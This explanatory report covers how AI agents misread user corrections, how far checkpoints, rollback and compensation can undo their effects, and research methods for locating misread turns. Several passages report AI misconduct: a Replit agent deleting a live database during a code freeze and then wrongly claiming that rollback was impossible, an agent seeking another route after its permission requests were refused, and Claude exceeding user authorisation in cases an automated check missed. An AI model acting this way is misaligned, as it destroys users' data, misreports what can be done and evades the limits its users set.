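In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully (61%) and those who did not (67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

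In a survey of developers' self-reported habits, those who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of changed text, were less likely to approve four of seven types of action without close review. People may check more carefully when they can see the change, although careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

Most of the same developers (57%) still wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), compared with 34% for a risky or destructive command. A permission request doesn't check the agent's understanding, because it asks for approval to run a command without showing how the agent interpreted the instruction.

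Automated checks can also misread the user. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to overwrite the project's history.

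A refusal can be just as ambiguous as an instruction. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent then tried another route to the same goal, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. The agent may have taken each "no" as an objection to one command, when the user objected to the goal. If the agent had asked "Change the stay to four nights?" instead of requesting permission to open the booking page, it would have learned much more from a "no".

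## What do checkpoints and undo restore?

A checkpoint is a saved state, and rollback means returning to it and discarding everything after it. Many coding agents now let users roll back, so a user who discovers that the agent misread a correction can return to the moment before the mistake. But a checkpoint rarely covers everything the misreading has affected. Suppose an agent keeps the trip budget in a file and takes "four, not three" to mean four days of meals. It saves that as a note for future trips and books three hotel nights. The misreading now affects the conversation, the file, the agent's memory and the hotel's records.

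### Four layers

| Layer | In the trip example | What can go wrong if only this layer is not restored |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The budget file lists four days of meals | The model edits a file that no longer matches the conversation |
| Conversation | The messages and answers that led to 520 | The model reads its old answer and repeats it |
| Working state and stored memory | The note about four days of meals | The misreading comes back in a later conversation |
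| Outside systems | The booking for three nights | The agent books again, and the user has two bookings |

An ordinary chat model infers its working state from the context, so cutting the conversation back to an earlier point usually restores that state too. For this reason, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats an agent's beliefs as always recoverable, but the outside world as only partly recoverable. Memory stored outside the conversation needs its own undo. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every change and lets the user ask for an earlier version in ordinary language. It restores the whole memory at once, so useful notes from later turns disappear along with the bad one. The system could also misread the undo request, as it could any other message.

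Restoring one layer without the others can be worse than restoring nothing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier step of its work. The system restores the conversation and the files together, then adds a note in which the agent explains what it learned from the failed attempt. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, removing one part of the system at a time.

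| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on without going back | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Conversation restored and note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored and note added, conversation left as it was | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files restored, no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation left the agent working on files with changes that its history no longer mentioned, and it did much worse than when nothing was restored. Restoring only the files was slightly better than restoring nothing, by about three tasks.

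### What Claude Code and similar tools save

Claude Code lets users restore files and the conversation separately. According to Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, it records the state of the code before every message the user sends. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. After that, restoring the files can fail.

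Claude Code has a menu that lists the user's earlier messages. For each one, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both to that point, although the code options appear only if Claude Code has recorded file changes since then. When the user restores the conversation, the original message returns to the input box, where they can reword it. The menu can also replace part of the conversation with a summary, but this doesn't undo anything, and a summary of the budget conversation could easily keep the four days of meals.

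Several kinds of change are outside the system's reach:

- It does not track files that the agent changes by running shell commands, such as a command that moves or deletes a file.
- It usually does not restore edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task.
- It normally misses edits that the user makes by hand in another program, or that another session makes at the same time, unless they affect the same files.
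- It skips files that are symbolic or hard links, and warns the user that it has done so.

The gap for shell commands is probably the most important, because an agent can change a file with a command as easily as with its editing tool. If it uses both, a rewind reverses only part of the work. The equivalent feature for developers who build their own agents has a similar limit, tracking only changes made through three editing tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to keep using version control such as Git, which stores a permanent history of a project's files.

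Other tools divide the layers differently. Salesforce's Agentforce coding assistant lets users restore files, the task or both to their state after any tool use, including one in the middle of a long run. Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, always restores the code and the agent's context together. This avoids a mismatch between the two, but users can't keep a useful discussion while discarding the code it produced. Kiro also doesn't track edits made outside the agent.

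### Two failures

A bug in Cursor, an AI code editor, caused the same mismatch that did the most damage in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment. A user reported in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* that the undo button removed the agent's message from the chat but left its edits in the files. A reply on Cursor's forum called this a known bug. When the editor failed to display a change properly, the buttons for keeping or undoing it did not appear, and restoring a checkpoint also failed. The reply suggested saving the project in Git before any large agent session.

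*Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* describes the same symptom in a version of Cursor from July 2025. In *Revert no longer works*, a user who hit a later failure writes that they no longer trust the editor to return them to an earlier state. Forum posts can't show how common the problem was, but it was easy to miss because the chat looked as if the undo had succeeded.

In the Replit case, by contrast, the agent said that undo was impossible when it was available. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze. It then told him that a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin wrote in a post of 19 July, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the agent had been wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it isn't clear how much of it was automatic.

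According to what appears to be Replit's description, quoted in The Stack, its rollback covers edits, database changes and the AI conversation. The agent had evidently not checked what the product could do. A model can be wrong about whether an action is reversible, just as it can about anything else, so users should check the product's menu or documentation before they give up on undoing it. Replit's chief executive announced improvements to rollback, an automatic separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

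### A misreading at turn 3, noticed at turn 7

Going back is straightforward if the user notices a misreading at once. It is harder if good work has followed, as in this version of the trip budget:

| Turn | The user writes | The model's response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "what will the trip cost?" | Budgets for three nights | 480 |
| 2 | "save that" | Writes the budget to a file | 480 |
| 3 | "four, not three" | Counts four days of meals | 520 |
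| 4 | "find me a train" | Adds a fare of 80 | 600 |
| 5 | "and a museum pass" | Adds 20 | 620 |
| 6 | "10% extra for emergencies" | Adds 62 | 682 |
| 7 | "why is the hotel still three nights?" | | |

For four nights, the first budget should have been 640. The train and the museum bring it to 740, and the 10% reserve brings it to 814.

With rollback, the user returns to the point just before turn 3, where the total was 480, and writes "the trip lasts four nights". They then have to repeat turns 4 to 6, including the search for a train.

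Branching starts a second version of the conversation from the same point and keeps the first. Claude Code has a command for this, and *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, can start a new agent from any point in another agent's record. The user still has to redo the later turns in the new branch, but can copy the train fare from the old one. If they branched from the wrong turn, they still have the original conversation. But if both branches write to the same budget file, one can overwrite the other's work.

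Selective undo reverses turn 3 and keeps the other turns. Removing the extra 40 for meals lowers the total from 620 to 580. The 62 for emergencies was 10% of 620, so it should now be 58. A system that reverses only the turn 3 edit would leave the 62 in place and, after the user's clearer correction, would calculate 802 instead of 814. To get this right, the system needs a record showing that turn 6 used the total and that turns 4 and 5 did not.

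The user could also skip undo and write "count four nights for the hotel too", which is probably quickest in a budget this short. But the old arithmetic stays in the context, where the model may copy it again.

Researchers worked on these choices long before language models. In *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (1984), James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider argued that interactive programs should explicitly support reversing past actions. Most programs then adopted linear undo, which can reverse an old command only by first reversing everything after it. Thomas Berlage's alternative, described in *A Selective Undo Mechanism for Graphical User Interfaces Based on Command Objects* (1994), creates a reversing command and runs it in the current state if it still makes sense there. In a drawing program, a user could undo colouring a circle after moving it, but not after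 deleting it.

Berlage's mechanism uses only the old command and the current state, not the commands in between. That suits drawings, where objects are mostly independent. It would not catch the stale reserve, because removing a day of meals makes sense on its own. A reply in *Cursor cannot revert back to previous prompts code* describes the same problem in code, with a small change made in one chat and a large feature built on it in another. Undoing only the small change leaves the feature referring to something that no longer exists.

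### Recording what depends on what

Tools that build software from source code already keep such records, and when one file changes, they rebuild only what depends on it. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to handle changes that arrive while an agent is working. The system records which pieces of information each step reads. When the user revises a piece of information, the system finds the steps that read it and every step that used their results. It stops or redoes those steps and keeps the others.

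REVISE also records which information influenced a decision. Suppose the agent had added the museum pass only because the total was below 650. The price of the pass doesn't depend on the number of nights, but the decision to include it does, so revising the number of nights would make the system reconsider that decision.

In two test applications running on Qwen3-14B, this took 44% and 31% fewer model calls than redoing everything after the first conflict, and the final results still matched those of a full restart. Other savings were smaller. The median time to finish fell by 5.9% in the first application, and the second processed 5.8% fewer tokens.

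These gains depend entirely on the records. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, REVISE restarted from the beginning. An ordinary chat has no such records, although reasoning formats with references between steps, like Schröppel's, would supply some of them. REVISE also receives each revision as a precise change to a named piece of information, so something else must interpret the user's message first. REVISE could keep turns 4 and 5 after the number of nights changed, but it could not determine that "four" meant nights.

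Many real revisions leave little of the earlier work to save. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users had queued while a coding agent was busy and classified 20 as revisions. Ten of these mainly called for redoing everything from some point onwards, and three affected a single chain of steps or the whole task. Only six seemed to leave an independent part of the work untouched. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of event, so the counts don't estimate how common each kind is.

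Even complete records can miss a dependency. The agent looked up the train fare without reading the number of nights in the budget, but a longer stay changes the return date and perhaps the fare. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes an agent that selects groups of patients for medical research. It makes the related point that when the meaning of a task changes, the system has to check earlier work against the new meaning, because the work's position in a graph of steps does not determine whether it is still valid.

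### Actions in the outside world

A system can't restore a hotel's database from its own snapshot, but it can send a cancellation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long transaction into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and gave each step a compensating step Cᵢ that cancels its effect. If the transaction fails after step j, the whole sequence is

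T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

An agent that booked a hotel and then a train would undo this by canceling the train first, then the hotel. This kind of undo, called compensation, may not restore the earlier state, since the hotel may keep a fee.

Several recent agent systems work this way. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect the recovery steps in such systems only after those steps have run. A user who could see in advance that a booking had no free cancellation might want the agent to ask before making it.

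Zhai and colleagues sort actions by how far an agent can reverse them:

| Class | Example | What undo can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Looking up hotel prices | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating the budget file | Deleting the file restores the earlier state exactly |
| Compensable | Booking a room | Cancelling helps, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file | Nothing |

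Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the recovery tools available. Deleting Lemkin's database would have been irreversible without Replit's rollback. IT Brew describes a Rubrik product that similarly takes snapshots of files, databases and configurations so that users can reverse an agent's changes. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

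Zhai and colleagues tested four ways of responding to a change of plan. DeepSeek-V3 organised events, arranged trips and published reports using simulated tools. Partway through, the user changed a requirement so that it conflicted with a compensable action the model had already taken. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed actions discarded |
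|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on with the new requirement and undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Return to just before the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Returning to the first conflict was about as good as restarting and discarded far less work, but it used more tokens (about 137,000 per run against 117,000). Its advantage over carrying on depended on the change and the model. When the user only added a requirement, undoing gave no benefit (3.60 against 3.63), and with GPT-4o-mini the average advantage shrank to 0.03 points.

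This method discards everything after the conflict, so the 0.78 is low partly because the user's change must usually have come almost immediately after the action it contradicted. If the user noticed at turn 7 a misreading from turn 3, it would discard the train and the museum.

Rollback can also make an agent repeat an action outside its workspace. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the purchase approved and authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or go ahead with a second supplier.

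In tests across five agent frameworks, a study cited in the review *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) produced double payments and other failures of this kind. The record of outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback. Planarian, a system in the review, takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. When the user rolls back, it runs those actions. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

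*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects on outside systems was even rarer.

### Repeating the misreading after a rollback

A rollback to turn 3 restores the conversation as it was at that point. If the user sends "four, not three" again, the model may well count four days of meals again. The user's clear complaint about the hotel came at turn 7, so the rollback deletes it.

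An agent that returns to a checkpoint therefore needs a record of what it learned. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, agents that went back without a note did worse than agents that carried on. One of their examples shows the effect of a note. GPT-5.4 mini was repairing an astronomy library and had to catalogue a set of images without altering six deliberately damaged ones. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

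The agent that carried on tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met all ten requirements. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, and added a note about the setting. The next attempt met all ten.

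Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested rollback and written lessons separately and together on simulated science experiments, using DeepSeek-V3. An agent without any recovery method completed 67.9% of the tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, written lessons alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%.

After a rollback, their system keeps general knowledge and the reasons for the failure, but drops statements about the current state, since the rollback may have made them false. For the trip budget, it should keep "'four' meant nights" and drop "the budget has four days of meals." A lesson can also be too broad. If the model concluded that the user never wants changes to the meals, it would resist a later correction to that line.

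Rolling back often does not make up for a poor diagnosis. GA-Rollback, an earlier 2025 method, rolled back about three times per task on the science experiments, versus about once for Yu and colleagues' system. With DeepSeek-V3, it did worse than the agent without recovery on all three of the group's benchmarks. These are one group's tests of a competing method, but the gap was large, with average success rates of 47.7% and 62.9%.

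All these systems also need a signal that something has gone wrong. In the main experiment with AgentRewind, an automatic checker told the agent after each submission the first requirement it had failed. Yu and colleagues had the same model, in a second role, review the work at intervals for signs such as repeated actions. A misread correction may produce neither signal. For example, the budget of 682 is internally consistent, with three hotel nights, four days of meals and correct sums, so the agent had no reason to go back until the user looked at the hotel line.

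## How can a system find the correction it misread?

A user who rejects an answer often doesn't say where the mistake is. If the user in the seven-turn trip budget example had replied to the total of 682 with only "that can't be right", the mistake could have been in the hotel, the meals, the train or the reserve. The system could ask about each, start again, or try to work out which earlier message it misread.

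Morosini and colleagues' method, Loci, does the last of these. It calculates the probability that each interpretation the assistant has stored is wrong.

### A formal definition of a misreading

Suppose a traveller wants one particular flight, X, from a known list. Each exchange with the assistant rules some flights out. Let mᵢ(x) be 1 if flight x fits what the traveller meant in exchange i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let aᵢ(x) be the same for the requirement the assistant applied. The assistant has misread exchange i if

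aᵢ(x) ≠ mᵢ(x) for at least one flight x

In the earlier example, the assistant stored "not before 6 p.m." as "before 6 p.m.", so a 7 p.m. flight has m = 1 and a = 0, and a 3 p.m. flight has m = 0 and a = 1.

Loci looks only for misreadings that rule out what the user wants, so that aᵢ(X) = 0. If the assistant had stored no time limit, it might still propose a 3 p.m. flight that the user rejects, but Loci would have no wrong interpretation to find, because the right flight would still be on the list.

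### Scoring the interpretations

Suppose there are five flights, A to E, and the assistant has stored three interpretations: the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost under 200. Only flight A meets all three, so the assistant proposes it and the traveller says no. If the flight the traveller wants is on the list, at least one interpretation must be wrong.

Flights B and E are direct and cheap but leave in the evening. Flight C leaves in the afternoon and is cheap but has a stop. Flight D is direct but leaves in the evening and costs too much. If the traveller wants B, the assistant misread only the departure time. If the traveller wants D, it misread both the time and the price, which is less likely.

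Loci uses two numbers to turn this reasoning into probabilities. The reliability, ρ, is the assumed chance that an interpretation is right. The error weight, q, is the chance that the assistant would arrive at this particular interpretation if it had misread the exchange. Each flight gets a factor of ρ for every interpretation it fits and (1 − ρ)q for every one it doesn't. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A flight's weight is the product of its three factors, and dividing that by the total of all the weights (0.12375) gives the belief that the traveller wants that flight.

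| Flight | Before 6 p.m. | Direct | Under 200 | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.327 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.327 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00225 | 0.018 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.327 |

This assumes that all four flights were equally likely at the start. Otherwise, each weight is also multiplied by the flight's starting probability.

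An interpretation's score is the total belief in the flights it excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) [1 − aᵢ(x)]

"Before 6 p.m." excludes B, D and E, so its score is 0.327 + 0.018 + 0.327, or about 0.67. "Direct" excludes only C and scores 0.33, and "under 200" excludes only D and scores 0.02. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because the assistant may have made more than one mistake.

A simpler rule, which Morosini and colleagues call Counting, ranks each interpretation by how many flights would become possible if the assistant dropped only that one. Dropping "before 6 p.m." brings back B and E, dropping "direct" brings back C, and dropping "under 200" brings back nothing. The ranking is the same as Loci's in this example, but Counting ignores flight D because it would become possible only if the assistant dropped two interpretations.

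### Keep, check or remove

Loci compares the score of the most suspicious interpretation with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, Loci keeps all the interpretations and carries on. If the score is between the two, it asks the user about that interpretation. If the score reaches the upper threshold, it removes the interpretation without asking.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, a score of 0.67 leads the assistant to ask a question such as "Do you want to leave before 6 p.m.?" The traveller says no, the assistant drops the requirement, and flights B and E become possible. Dropping the requirement without asking would have saved a question here. But if the traveller had wanted an afternoon flight, the assistant might have had to ask about the time again.

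After each decision, Loci moves to the next most suspicious interpretation. "Direct" still scores 0.33, so the assistant asks about that too. This second question is unnecessary because every evening flight is direct. Loci could have inferred this from the traveller's "no", but in the guessing-game experiments a "no" only removed the rejected interpretation and left the other scores unchanged. The researchers chose this rule because rejecting a yes-or-no interpretation would also reveal the right answer.

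### Guessing games and task dialogues

Most of the experiments used a version of Twenty Questions, in which the assistant tries to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. In the controlled version, it chose from a fixed list of questions, and software planted misreadings at rates from 10% to 50%. In the free-form version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions, played the user and made its own mistakes. A third set of tests used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about finding hotels, restaurants and attractions, again with planted errors.

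The table shows the average number of interactions needed after the first failure. Questions, checks and wrong guesses each count as one, but removing an interpretation does not count.

| Method | Controlled game | Controlled game with 200 bird species | Free-form game | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Counting, always check | 13.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 3.33 |
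| Loci, always check | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 | 3.22 |
| Loci, always remove | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 | 2.13 |
| Loci, choose by threshold | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.63 |

The threshold policy performed best in all three guessing games. In the free-form game, checks made up 90% of the effort of always checking. Compared with always checking, the threshold policy used about seven fewer checks per recovery but about three more questions and wrong guesses. Its advantage over always removing is less certain within each category. For animals, the threshold policy averaged 10.6 and always removing averaged 12.5, with standard errors of 2.5 and 3.3. The researchers chose the thresholds separately for each category, using other examples from it, so a new application would need failed conversations of its own to set them.

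When Qwen3-8B replaced Llama, the threshold policy again needed the fewest interactions, averaging 9.9, compared with 13.3 for always checking and 47.6 for restarting. It recovered all 87 failed conversations, while restarting recovered 69.

In the controlled game, at the 10% error rate, Loci's top suspect was a real misreading in 50.9% of failed games, barely more than Counting's 50.0%. At the 50% rate, the figures were 74.4% and 62.8%. Part of that rise came from having more misreadings to find, since a random choice also improved from 25.6% to 54.9%. When the software planted exactly one misreading, Counting did slightly better than Loci, 73.7% against 71.9%. Loci's extra calculation therefore helps mainly when an assistant has misread several things.

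### Why restarting was cheap in the task dialogues

Restarting took more than five times as many interactions as the threshold policy in the free-form game, but only about a fifth more in the task dialogues, where it did slightly better than using Loci and always checking.

Restarting a failed task dialogue lost little, because the average one contained about two and a half stored interpretations and the details needed, such as the hotel's area and price range, were already known. After the failure, the simulated user gave the exact value for each detail and the assistant always read it correctly. A restart therefore took between 3.15 and 3.19 interactions, whatever the original error rate.

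In the controlled game, the software kept inserting misreadings after a restart, so the assistant could fail in the same way again. The number of interactions needed rose from 16.4 at the 10% error rate to 122.0 at the 50% rate.

The same conditions explain why always removing suspicious interpretations worked best in the task dialogues. If one clear question can recover a lost detail, checking it first takes as much effort as asking for it again. Similarly, a user working on a short trip budget can replace the whole conversation by writing "four nights, hotel 120, meals 40" in a new chat. Restarting after a long search for trains and hotels discards much more, and the user may not remember every requirement they gave.

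### The model that made the mistake was poor at finding it

Morosini and colleagues also had Llama rank its own interpretations by how likely each was to need repair. They gave it the questions, answers, remaining candidates and rejected guesses. When the assistant always checked the top-ranked interpretation, recovery took an average of 21.2 interactions with Llama's ranking and 12.5 with Loci's. Checking the latest interpretation first had taken 20.2 in the main comparison, so Llama's ranking seems to have helped little.

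The model probably misses its mistake because it checks the step using the same false information that caused it. In these games, the model decides whether each candidate fits the user's answer. If it wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly, it will remove the penguin when the user says the animal can't fly, and later judge that step correct. An 8B model may also be bad at this kind of diagnosis in general. The researchers did not test whether a larger or different model would do better.

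A second study found that even a separate model can adopt the assistant's mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, in which a model called the analyser first works out what the user wants from the user's messages alone, then checks the assistant's answers against it. When the analyser could also read the assistant's messages during the first step, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% on database queries. With no analysis, accuracy on the three tasks was 60%, 16% and 4%. Accuracy remained lower even when the analyser was told to rely only on what the user had said. These were single runs on about 20 difficult conversations per task, but the drops are large.

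### What Loci takes for granted

Loci needs a complete list of the things a user might want. This is reasonable for flights and hotel rooms, but nobody can list every essay a user might want. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the possibilities. The list could omit the exact flight the user wants, because any evening flight on it would count as evidence against "before 6 p.m." But it must include options that contradict the assistant's interpretation. A model that has read "four" as days of meals would have to come up with four nights as an alternative, which it failed to do the first time.

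The method also assumes that the user's goal never changes. Some MultiWOZ users change or withdraw a requirement, but the researchers cut those dialogues off just before that happened, so the tests leave out changes of mind, as Chen and colleagues' tests did. If a traveller switched from three nights to four, Loci might still find and remove "three nights", but it would give the earlier message as much weight as the later one.

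In every test, the simulated user answered all checks correctly. A real user who clicks "yes" without reading could make things much worse. In the flight example, suppose the traveller carelessly confirms the wrong interpretation, "before 6 p.m.". Loci then rules out B, D and E, leaving only C. The score for "direct" rises to 1, so the assistant drops that requirement, even though it was correct, and proposes an afternoon flight with a stop.

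The reliability ρ is a smaller concern. In the controlled games, Loci received the true error rate, which a real system would not know. But in the free-form game, the threshold policy averaged between 8.4 and 9.8 interactions for any assumed value of ρ from 0.5 to 0.95. The results depended more on how much of the conversation the simulated user could see. When it saw only the current question, the threshold policy was best in two of the four categories instead of all four.

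No person took part in these recoveries, and both models in the free-form games had only about 8 billion parameters. Larger models would probably judge the candidates more accurately and misread less often, so it is unclear how much Loci would help them.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

Instead of trying to find the misread turn, AC3 discards the conversation when its analyser finds a problem in the assistant's work. It then gives the assistant a fresh summary of the request, along with any earlier work the analyser judged correct. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested a less drastic step, deleting all the assistant's messages, and found that it could recover some of the accuracy models lose when mathematics problems arrive in pieces.

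The table shows success rates for the two approaches. The database requests arrived in pieces, and the customer-service tasks required the assistant to run tests on a phone line and remember the results.

| Task and model | Full conversation | Assistant's messages deleted | Rebuilt by AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, GPT-5.4-mini | 56.1% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| Customer service, GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
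| Customer service, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Customer service, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

For the database queries, the user's messages contained everything the model needed, but in customer service, the test results appeared only in the assistant's messages. Without those results, the assistant repeated the same tests until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this failure but did no better than leaving the conversation unchanged. It appeared to do worse, but with only 19 tasks, run three times each, the difference could be due to chance.

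AC3 is also much less selective than Loci. The researchers identified harmful passages in the assistant's messages by removing each passage in turn and measuring whether accuracy rose. AC3 removed all seven of the harmful passages they could check, but it kept only 5 of 66 passages overall and none of the useful ones. The improvement therefore comes from restating the request rather than from picking out the mistake.

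An ordinary summary does not have the same effect. When the researchers asked a model to summarize each database conversation faithfully, accuracy fell slightly, to between 47.7% and 53.3%. They found no assistant errors flagged in the 340 summaries they examined, so a misreading would have passed into the summary uncorrected.

"Four, not three" would be a hard case for AC3. In the trip budget, the figure of three nights appears only in the model's answer, which the analyser doesn't have access to when it works out the request. The analyser might infer that "four" means nights, but it has less information than the model that misread the correction. The researchers did not measure how well the analyser handles messages that refer to something only the assistant has written.

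*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) also found that the value of the assistant's messages depends on the task. It gave models a ready-made conversation written by GPT-5.5, either complete or with the assistant's content removed. On tasks where models tended to be misled by their own outdated answers, they did almost as well with the user's messages alone as with the full conversation. On tasks with an easily forgotten condition, such as a safety rule, the ready-made conversation no longer helped once GPT-5.5's replies were removed, apparently because those replies had kept repeating the condition.

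### Rewriting the history or planning a recovery

Other systems choose among several kinds of repair. In *ACR* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a small trained model called the router reads the conversation and picks one of six operations, or none. The operations include cutting the conversation back to the point where the reasoning went wrong, rewriting a false statement in place, and copying an important requirement to the end. A second trained component carries out the change, and the main model then reads only the new version.

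With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of exactly right answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, from 18.4% to 35.1%. The 18.4% is from the same system before its router and rewriting component were trained. Training the model itself to search for information did slightly better, at 37.0%, but used far more training examples. An outside check can catch false statements in answers to factual questions like these, but not a misreading of what a traveller wanted.

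*ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) leaves the conversation history unchanged. A separate model checks the conversation for known kinds of problems, such as a "that" with no clear meaning or a request the service can't fulfil. It then inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning before the agent replies. The plan is to file an internal report and continue helping the user if the request is ambiguous, or to hand the user over to a person if the request is unsupported.

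ReIn, which inserts a recovery plan, greatly increased the success of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in simulated airline and shop conversations. On ambiguous requests, the agents almost never succeeded without the plan. But success required filing a report, a procedure the researchers had invented for the study, so the low starting point is weak evidence of how well the agents understood the user. In a fairer comparison, putting the recovery instructions in the agent's standing instructions also helped, though less than inserting the plan at the right moment. ReIn detects unclear messages but doesn't identify which earlier message the agent misread.

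### Finding the place by trial

A system could also look for the mistake by changing one part of the conversation at a time and seeing whether the result improves. Li and colleagues did this by replacing single responses in failed conversations with "Acknowledged". On average, 31.5% of the replacements within a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made it worse. A response's position had little to do with the effect, so going back to the most recent answer is not a reliable shortcut.

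The same approach works inside a single chain of thought. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at 2026 AIME problems, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples shown, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer. Past a certain point, the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Cutting just before the drop keeps the useful reasoning that a restart would throw away.

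Both experiments relied on an answer key to tell which changes had helped. For the trip budget, a system could replace each earlier answer and produce several new totals, but only the user knows which total matches the trip. Showing two or three of those totals with their assumptions, such as "640 with four hotel nights, 520 with three", would let the user choose without finding the mistake.
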